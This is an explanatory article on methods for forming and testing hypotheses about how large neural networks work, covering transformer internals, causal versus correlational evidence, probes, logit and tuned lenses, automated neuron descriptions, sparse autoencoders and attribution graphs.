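# Methods for forming and testing hypotheses about how large neural networks work

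## What a hypothesis about a neural network claims

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an optimisation procedure runs the network on many examples and repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. People design the procedure and choose the data, but nobody writes down the steps by which the finished network completes a sentence or recognises a face. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those steps from the trained network's internals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) compares this work to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software. Researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test those hypotheses.

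Anyone who has a network's weights can read every one of them, record every intermediate number exactly, overwrite any of those numbers and repeat the experiment with the same result, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to the situation of a physicist who already knows every particle and force and can move each atom at will. That physicist would still have to explain how the weather works. Networks are hard to explain because they are so complex. The largest have hundreds of billions of weights, and looking at a single weight on its own reveals almost nothing. Networks also don't always solve problems the way a person would. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned addition on a clock face, where the sum wraps around to zero. It used a Fourier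 transform, a decomposition into waves, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

### One sentence through a transformer

The transformer is the design behind most current language models. Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a good model continues with "Paris". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. In Gaperon, the language model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, each vector has 4,096 entries. These vectors are the starting values of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer of the transformer reads from and adds to. Gaperon has 32 layers, and each one updates the stream *h* twice:

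h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. Every layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel. At each position, a head computes three short vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average the values and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream. On the Eiffel prompt, a head at "in" might put most of its weight on "Tower" and so move information about the landmark to "in". Heads cannot use information from later positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt.

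The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, processes each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Training sets the weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. A neuron is one hidden unit in this layer, and its output is one entry of σ(W₁h + b₁). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that heads mainly route and combine information across positions, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve facts.

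After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, so a lower probability gives a higher loss. If the text continued with "Paris" and the model assigned "Paris" a probability of 0.8, the loss is about 0.22. If the probability was 0.1, the loss is about 2.3.

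An activation is any number or vector that the network computes internally while processing an input. Recording just Gaperon's residual stream, once per layer, yields 131,072 numbers for every token. Researchers can still ask what any one component contributed, because the final stream is, apart from a rescaling step, the sum of the initial vector and everything that the heads and MLPs added.

A feature is a direction or unit in activation space (the space in which each activation vector is a point) that researchers propose represents one concept. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that they propose carries out one behaviour. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. This would explain why many neurons respond to unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI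 Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) illustrates superposition with toy models and a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains unproven in large language models, because neurons can also respond to unrelated things when there are no more features than neurons.

### Four kinds of claim

Papers about neural networks use similar words for at least four different claims, each of which needs its own evidence. A paper may claim that a network encodes some property X, that it uses X, that it runs an algorithm A, or that training produced A for a reason R.

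A network encodes X if its activations carry information about X. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines this as mutual information, I(activations; X), above some small threshold, where mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. This condition is weak because activations can carry a trace of X too faint for any decoder to recover X reliably. Very powerful decoders create the opposite problem. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that, given a sufficiently complicated decoder, one could say that the retina represents the identity of objects. The light pattern on the retina does contain that information, but nearly all the processing needed to recognize the objects still has to be done. A finding that I(activations; X) > 0 is therefore of little use unless researchers also report which decoder can recover X, and how well.

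To claim that a network uses X is to claim that setting X to different values inside the network changes the distribution of its outputs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows how much use can differ from encoding in a vision transformer that counts objects. The study used probes, which are small classifiers that read a property off a network's activations, and patching, which replaces activations with the values they take on a different input. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the tokens covering the objects, but patching those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. The first result illustrates the familiar warning that a network may not use a property that a probe can read. I think the second is at least as important,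 because a researcher who looked for the count with probes alone would have missed the layers where the object tokens affect the answer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a third condition, taken from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, that a network represents a property only if it can also misrepresent it. To test this, researchers can copy the relevant activations from an input that has the property into a run on an input that lacks it. The network should then treat the second input as if it had the property. Almost any damage to a network lowers its performance, so a test that requires this specific mistake is harder to pass by accident than one that requires only a drop in performance.

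Claiming that a network runs algorithm A goes further, because it means specifying what operation each part performs and how the operations fit together. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that showing that a part matters does not establish what it does. In their example, suddenly silencing one song region in zebra finches stops the birds singing properly, whereas permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary deficit. The difference arises because sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits. Similarly, when researchers ablate an attention head (remove its contribution), later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. The measured effect therefore combines what the head itself does with how later components respond to its removal.

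Even a correct list of what each part does does not show how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on mice preparing a movement, where activity in both halves of a motor region predicts what the animal will do. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity pattern quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the waiting period ended. The researchers needed both results to see that each half could hold the plan and restore the other.

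An explanation can produce the same outputs as a network by different steps, so matching outputs do not show that it describes how the network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the outputs match, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate values also match at each stage.

Why training produced a mechanism is a separate question, and Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that most interpretability work neglects it. Their best example is neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class of object. These neurons seemed to offer a way to understand how the classifiers worked, but later studies found that such selectivity damaged performance and traced it to a leftover from early training. The neurons were selective, as observed, but it was wrong to assume that training had kept them because they helped.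 Testing a claim about why a mechanism formed means altering the training. In one study that Biderman and colleagues cite, researchers changed when a language model developed internal syntactic structure, and confirmed that this structure brought on a later jump in grammatical ability. Such work is still uncommon. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) likewise finds that the field has mostly described which mechanisms networks learned, and less often how and why they form.

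### Pearl's ladder and the refusal example

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on the next. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to refusal, when a chat model declines a harmful request.

On the rung of association, researchers observe the model without intervening. They collect prompts, label each by whether the model refused or complied (y), record the activations at some layer (h), and check whether h helps predict y, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). A positive result shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or even that the model represents refusal there. For example, earlier layers might detect that a prompt mentions weapons, and this could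 affect both the recorded activations and the decision to refuse by separate routes.

Intervention means overwriting h with a chosen value h̃ and letting the rest of the computation run. Pearl writes this as do(h := h̃). Researchers then compare p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary rate of refusal. If the rate changes, intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. That rules out the weapons story as a full account, but it does not make the layer *the* refusal mechanism, because other routes through the network may have the same effect. It also does not show that the edit will work on new jailbreaks, which are prompts that people write to get round a model's refusals. A known direction in the residual stream can steer models towards or away from refusing, but Barez and colleagues point out that other structures may also control refusal and that nobody has ruled them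 out.

A counterfactual question concerns one particular run, such as which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt x₀ on which a jailbreak succeeded. A good answer supports a claim about that run, but not about other prompts unless researchers also have a structural model, an account of how the relevant variables depend on one another. Pearl's method has three steps: inferring the background conditions behind the observed run, changing the variable of interest, and working out the consequences with those background conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that ordinary patching performs only the second step, and they consider most counterfactual claims about networks unverifiable without controlled supervision.

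A network with fixed weights gives the same logits every time it runs on the same input x₀, so rerunning x₀ with edited activations shows what the network would have output if those activations had taken the edited values. A counterfactual claim is harder to test when it names a concept. To test "The model would have refused had it recognised the request as harmful", a researcher must say which activations amount to recognising harm, and what should stay the same while they change. An edit that induces refusal might instead have made the request look ungrammatical or suspicious to the model.

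The ladder matches the four kinds of claim only partly. Association can establish that a network encodes a property, and intervention can establish that the network uses it. Showing that a network runs a particular algorithm usually requires many interventions and the elimination of rival explanations, while claims about training need interventions on the training run. Ordinary verbs make these claims hard to tell apart. "Encodes", for example, can mean that a probe succeeded or that the network depends on the property. In a pilot audit of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence supported.

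### What would count against an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by its explanations, which must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation concerns the network itself and why it gives the probabilities it does, not the software around it that picks tokens, calls tools or prompts the model repeatedly. People mostly deal with whole systems, however, and an account of the network may not explain what an elaborate system does.

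An explanation is ontic if it refers to things that exist in the network, not to convenient fictions that help a person predict the network's behavior. It is causal-mechanistic if it describes every step of the process from input to output. A correlation does not do this, and neither does a statement of purpose. For example, "the heart is for pumping blood" does not explain how the heart pumps.

An explanation is falsifiable if some possible result would show it to be wrong. Suppose a particular attention head is proposed to carry the landmark's city from "Tower" to the last position of the Eiffel prompt. Replacing that head's output with its value on "The Colosseum is in" should then raise the probability of "Rome". Ablating the head should lower the probability of "Paris", but ablating it on a prompt about cookery should change little. If the replacement leaves "Paris" untouched, that is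 strong evidence against the proposal. If the ablation has no effect on "Paris", that is weaker evidence, because later components can compensate. The claim that "the model understands landmarks" rules out none of these results. Biderman and colleagues ask for predictions that reach beyond the examples on which researchers found the mechanism: when the model will generalise, when it will fail, and which interventions would change that.

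A hypothesis also needs to state in advance how large the change must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that the measure of precision is itself a choice. Without a stated measure and threshold, a rise in the probability of "Rome" from 0.1% to 0.3% could be called either a success or a failure.

A failed test seldom shows exactly what is wrong with a hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues note that the fault may lie in the description of the parts or in how researchers divided the network into parts. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the choice of unit (neuron, feature, head or circuit) as a hypothesis too. For example, if patching one head does not produce "Rome", perhaps no head carries the city forward, or perhaps six heads do so together and the experiment changed only one.

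## Observation: probes, lenses and automatic descriptions

Hypotheses usually begin with observation: researchers record activations and look for patterns without changing anything inside the network. For example, someone might propose that one attention head carries the city from "Tower" to the end of the Eiffel prompt after noticing that the head put most of its attention weight on "Tower", or that a readout of the residual stream showed "Paris" halfway through the network. Such evidence shows only association, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder, but it takes little compute to collect because running a text through the model once produces all the activations.

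### The inputs that activate a unit most

The simplest method is to pick a neuron, run a large collection of text through the network, sort the texts by how strongly they activate the neuron, and read the top ten. If they share a topic or a grammatical form, researchers hypothesize that the neuron detects it. They can do the same for any direction v in activation space by ranking the texts by the dot product ⟨x, v⟩, where x is a text's activation vector.

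In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at which sentences most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. For neuron 221 in the last layer, each of three datasets seemed to give a clear answer when viewed alone, but the answers differed. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events. Those from novels showed characters taking documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie out of briefcases and pockets.

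Neuron 221 was not unusual, since each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random draws. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons but in only 14% of the random draws, so the top examples did have something in common. However, they also found patterns in 82% of the sets of top examples for randomly chosen directions, which nobody had reason to think were meaningful.

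Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this largely to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences furthest along a direction therefore tend to be neighbours, which is why they share a topic. Some directions did keep their meaning across datasets. In any one dataset, a common word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for about a quarter of the word–neuron pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed such a trend in all four datasets, but that is still far more than expected by chance.

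The obvious remedy is to draw examples from several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, a 2024 study of how attention heads and neurons interact, took each set of top prompts from at least two parts of a mixed corpus. Activation strength matters too. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that descriptions based only on the strongest examples often fit those examples but miss the weaker ones. Sampling evenly across the range of strengths, however, can produce descriptions too broad to be useful.

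Even a varied sample can fit two interpretations of a neuron equally well. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model whose training data mention only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that activates on every doctor might detect the profession or the gender. Distinguishing the two requires a different kind of example, such as a sentence about a male nurse.

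### Reading a prediction partway through

The logit lens shows which token a transformer would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive it from the model's ordinary output. If h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, F_ℓ is what that layer adds, and W_U is the final matrix that produces logits, then

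logits = LayerNorm[h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ) + … + F_L(h_L)] W_U

where LayerNorm is the rescaling step before the output. The logit lens drops everything that the remaining layers would have added:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm[h_ℓ] W_U

On the Eiffel prompt, a researcher would apply this at the token "in" after every layer and note where "Paris" first appears near the top of the list. The heads and MLPs just before that point are natural candidates for what raised its rank.

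On GPT-2, the lens's predictions move fairly steadily towards the final answer, but Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. The lens is also systematically biased towards some tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo, its average predictions differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. On the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large model from another family, Pythia, differed by 0.0068 bits.

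One reason is that later layers may add something other than zero on average, so removing their contribution gives the output matrix a vector unlike any it normally receives. Another is that the same information can take a different form at different layers. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix A_ℓ and vector b_ℓ at each layer:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to match the model's final distribution as closely as possible. The resulting predictions were more accurate and much less biased. Because the target is the model's own prediction rather than the correct answer, training does little to teach the lens facts that the model lacks. But the lens could still learn to turn an early trace of "Eiffel" into "Paris" before the model itself does.

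Recent studies tend to use the logit lens cautiously. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), on how language models choose between scripts, applies the lens only to the last ten layers, because readouts from earlier layers can be poorly calibrated. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses a task with known intermediate values and tracks the probability that the lens gives to the correct value at each position. This is a stricter test than browsing top tokens because it can fail, but even a clear success doesn't show that the model uses the value. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and that they may rely on information that never appears as a top token. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) therefore pairs its lens readings with interventions on the same activations.

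### Probes and control tasks

The logit lens can only find things that correspond to tokens. To look for a property such as part of speech, researchers collect words with known labels, record the activation vector h for each, and train a linear probe:

p(y | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Researchers train the probe by choosing A and b to minimise the average of −log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) over the labelled examples, where yᵢ is the correct label for example i. This is the same kind of loss used to train a language model, but here the network's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on examples not used in training.

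High accuracy is ambiguous because the probe can learn the task itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of "walk": a probe could recognise the word and memorise that it goes with "verb", without using any information the network has computed about the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by such memorisation. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "walk" might be labelled an adjective in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to identify the word and remember its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

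Their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, show why the subtraction matters:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on real tags but by 21.6 points on random ones, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes it easier to tell words apart.

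Selectivity also has problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests for a property by prompting the model instead of training a separate classifier. This method scored 74.5% on random tags, 19.8 points below its score on real ones, which made it the least selective method in the study, although another comparison there suggested the opposite. The study questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. A network's activations encode the identity of each word, which is half of what the control task requires. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends judging a probe's accuracy and complexity together, since researchers can easily game either one alone.

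A control also has to account for the shortcut a probe could actually use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserved that shortcut but removed any other link between activations and labels. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 probes beat the control, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Gaps this large are good evidence that the probes use information other than position.

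### Information that a network carries but does not use

A selective probe can still find information that the network doesn't need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, since it never varied. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from word vectors learned in earlier training. With random initial word vectors, accuracy for the same design fell to about 61%.

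Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, responded by removing the property and checking whether the network got worse. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, then projected the activations so that they no longer varied along the directions the probe had used. They trained another probe on what remained and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was about 94% with the words visible in the input.

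| Property removed | Probe accuracy beforehand | Directions removed, of 768 | BERT's accuracy afterwards | After random removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could easily find where phrases start, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. The clearest evidence that BERT uses a property is for part of speech. Removing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. Accuracy recovered when Elazar and colleagues supplied the tags again and retrained the output stage. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing them meant deleting 738 of 768 directions, and deleting that many ruins BERT's predictions whichever directions are chosen.

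Even the result for phrases depends on the setting. When the researchers hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts reduced performance by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends reduced it by 1.5, while the random controls reduced it by less than half a point. Amnesic probing also removes only the information that linear probes can find and anything that correlates with it. Because it alters activations, it is already an intervention.

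### Descriptions written by a language model

Nobody can read the top examples for millions of units. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated this work with GPT-4. The model was given passages of text with a neuron's activation on each token, and it wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. A second copy was given only the description and predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, released descriptions of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

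In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they generated sentences that fitted the description and searched for text that activated the neuron. The neurons activated on 64% of the words and phrases that their descriptions covered (precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the words and phrases that activated the neurons (recall). They found no evidence that the neurons had the causal roles the descriptions implied.

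A poor description can do so well because each score came from ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". The mistake shows only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.5%.

Later scoring methods test a description on whole passages or marked words. In detection, a language model reads the description and predicts which passages activate the unit. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the unit. Comparing the two scores can help locate a fault in the description. EleutherAI, a research group, discusses a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is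 too narrow. According to Paulo and colleagues, a description that names the right token but not its context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

These scores are unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are separate networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the wording and the model that wrote the descriptions. Together these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE, which is often what researchers want to compare. Detection was the most stable score overall, but with a fresh draw of examples, stable differences between features explained only 18% of the variance in detection scores in one model and 7% in the other. The ten best features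 on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, even though average scores barely changed. A feature that scores differently on Wikipedia and on computer code may be specialised, but specialisation does not explain differences between two draws from the same corpus. Researchers who select a feature for its high score should at least score it again on new examples.

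Sampling remains a problem with human raters. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a crowdsourced study of neuron descriptions, used three raters and 180 inputs per neuron and expected errors of 20–25% in the estimated correlations.

Even a stable, high score would be evidence only of association. According to Joshi and colleagues, such a description predicts when a feature activates on new text but doesn't establish its causal role. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and both explanations predict the same activations on every text.

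### What observation can rule out

A failed probe is evidence that a property is not easy to read from a given layer, but it does not prove that the network doesn't use the property. A different kind of probe might have detected it, and the object-counting vision transformer relied on middle-layer activations that probes could barely read. Elazar and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that if a probe does no better than chance, the network cannot be using the property.

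Claims about when a unit activates are easier to reject, because researchers can test them by observing the network without altering it. GPT-4 described one GPT-2 neuron as responding to "days of the week", but Huang and colleagues found that it activated on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday" in their test sentences, so the description was wrong as it stood. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing descriptions for a million features at $200, so researchers can also afford to discard most of them.

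## Substitute models: sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

The million features in that cost estimate came from an SAE, which is one kind of substitute model. Researchers replace part of an unreadable network with a substitute that behaves almost the same but is made of parts people can describe, and then study the substitute. These parts are more useful for forming hypotheses than neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but a finding about the substitute may not hold for the original network.

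### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be an activation vector, for example from the residual stream. In the standard design that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their starting point, an encoder turns x into a much longer list z of feature activations, and a decoder rebuilds x from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

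x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term adds up the feature activations, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them above zero. Without that second term, the SAE could rebuild x from thousands of features at once, which would be no easier to read than x itself.

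Suppose a network's activations have two entries but represent three concepts: French text along (1, 0), legal language along (0, 1) and recipes along (−0.6, −0.8). An SAE has learned these directions and uses them in both encoder and decoder, with b_pre = 0 and every entry of b_enc equal to −0.3. For x = (2, 0.3), the dot products with the three directions are 2, 0.3 and −1.44. Adding −0.3 to each and applying ReLU gives z = (1.7, 0, 0), so the SAE describes x only as French text. The reconstruction is (1.7, 0), with a squared error of 0.18. If λ = 0.6, the penalty is 1.02 and the loss is 1.20. A perfect reconstruction with z = (2, 0.3, 0) has no error but a penalty of 1.38, so the simpler description has the lower loss.

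The penalty pulls every activation towards zero, which can make the reconstruction less accurate. In the example, setting z to (2, 0, 0) would halve the error to 0.09 and be just as simple, but its loss is higher, at 1.29. Gao and colleagues avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k highest-scoring features, whatever their size. With k = 1 and no bias, their method gives (2, 0, 0).

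Gao and colleagues used this method to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. In SAEs this large, many features stop activating during training. Only 12 million features remained active in an earlier SAE with 34 million, but Gao and colleagues reduced the inactive share to 7%.

Researchers train an SAE without specifying which concepts to look for, so they have to label its features afterwards, and automatic descriptions of features are uncertain. An interpretable feature also does not prove that the network learned a concept during training. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), SAEs can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

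### What the reconstruction leaves out

To find out how much the reconstruction error matters, researchers replace x with x̂, run the rest of the network, and measure how much worse it predicts text. They have usually reported the result as the percentage of "loss recovered", where 0% means doing no better than setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a bad reconstruction scores well. They propose measuring instead how much training compute a model would need to predict text equally well. Their GPT-4 SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

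Both figures can be true because the last small improvements in loss take a great deal of compute. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.5, which rises to 11.5 with its activations zeroed and to 1.68 with the SAE in place. The SAE has recovered 98.2% of the difference. But if loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would also have a loss of 1.68. The compute figure is less misleading because it compares the substitute with working language models rather than a broken one. Someone who understood every feature in that SAE would understand something that predicts text far less well than GPT-4.

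Larger SAEs have lower reconstruction error, but Gao and colleagues fitted their results much better by assuming that some error would remain at any size. This remaining error might be unstructured noise in the activations. Current SAEs certainly miss more than noise, though. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) notes that larger SAEs pick up new concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. Low error would not be enough either, because an SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything, by giving every possible activation its own feature.

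### Tracing the steps behind one answer

An SAE rewrites the activations at one point in a network, so it does not show how the network computed them. A transcoder comes closer. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output by way of sparse features, so the features stand in for the computation itself. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version, in which a feature at one layer can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

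a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{m ≤ ℓ} W_dec,m→ℓ a_m

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ the feature activations and ŷ_ℓ the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. As with an SAE, training balances reconstruction error against sparsity.

Replacing all the MLPs with these features produces a replacement model. The largest replacement model of an 18-layer language model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original predicted the next token incorrectly or with more than 80% confidence.

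Half is not good enough for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected model for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's errors as fixed terms, and freeze the attention patterns (the weights with which each head averages over positions) and the rescaling factors at their original values. The corrected model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. The construction guarantees this match, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

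Freezing makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. If feature s has activation a_s, its contribution to a later feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where w_{s→t} adds up every direct route from s to t, whether along the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 2. The input to t, before its threshold, is the sum of all such contributions. Drawing the features as nodes and the contributions as arrows gives an attribution graph.

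About a hundred features are active at each token, so even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm removes the features with little influence on the answer, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Researchers then read examples of text that activate the remaining features, label them, and group those with the same role. For instance, in a prompt whose answer was an acronym, three features responded to different forms of "digital", but only the word's first letter mattered. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough, so a finished diagram with a dozen boxes depends a good deal on human judgement.

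The companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly continued with "Austin". It could have worked out the state first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, and the graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas promoted features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". A more direct path also ran from Dallas to "Austin".

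The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects. Pushing the Dallas features to a negative value weakened the Texas features but barely changed the features for saying a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital produced answers that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features found with a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

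The swap is good evidence that Haiku can use a separate representation of the state, because a model with only a memorised link from Dallas to Austin should not have behaved this way. It does not show how much Haiku's ordinary answer depends on that representation and how much on the memorised link.

Some checks support only part of an explanation. For 36 + 59, the graph showed one path computing the last digit while others estimated the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing those for a final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The results still supported separate paths for the last digit and the rough size, but not this simple account of which digits the model was adding.

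Some agreement between graph and experiment is also automatic. The intervention holds everything up to a chosen layer at preset values, so direct effects before that layer have to match. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answers. The graphs don't explain why an attention head attends where it does, because its attention pattern is frozen. In the acronym prompt, "National" seemed to matter very little, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affected attention.

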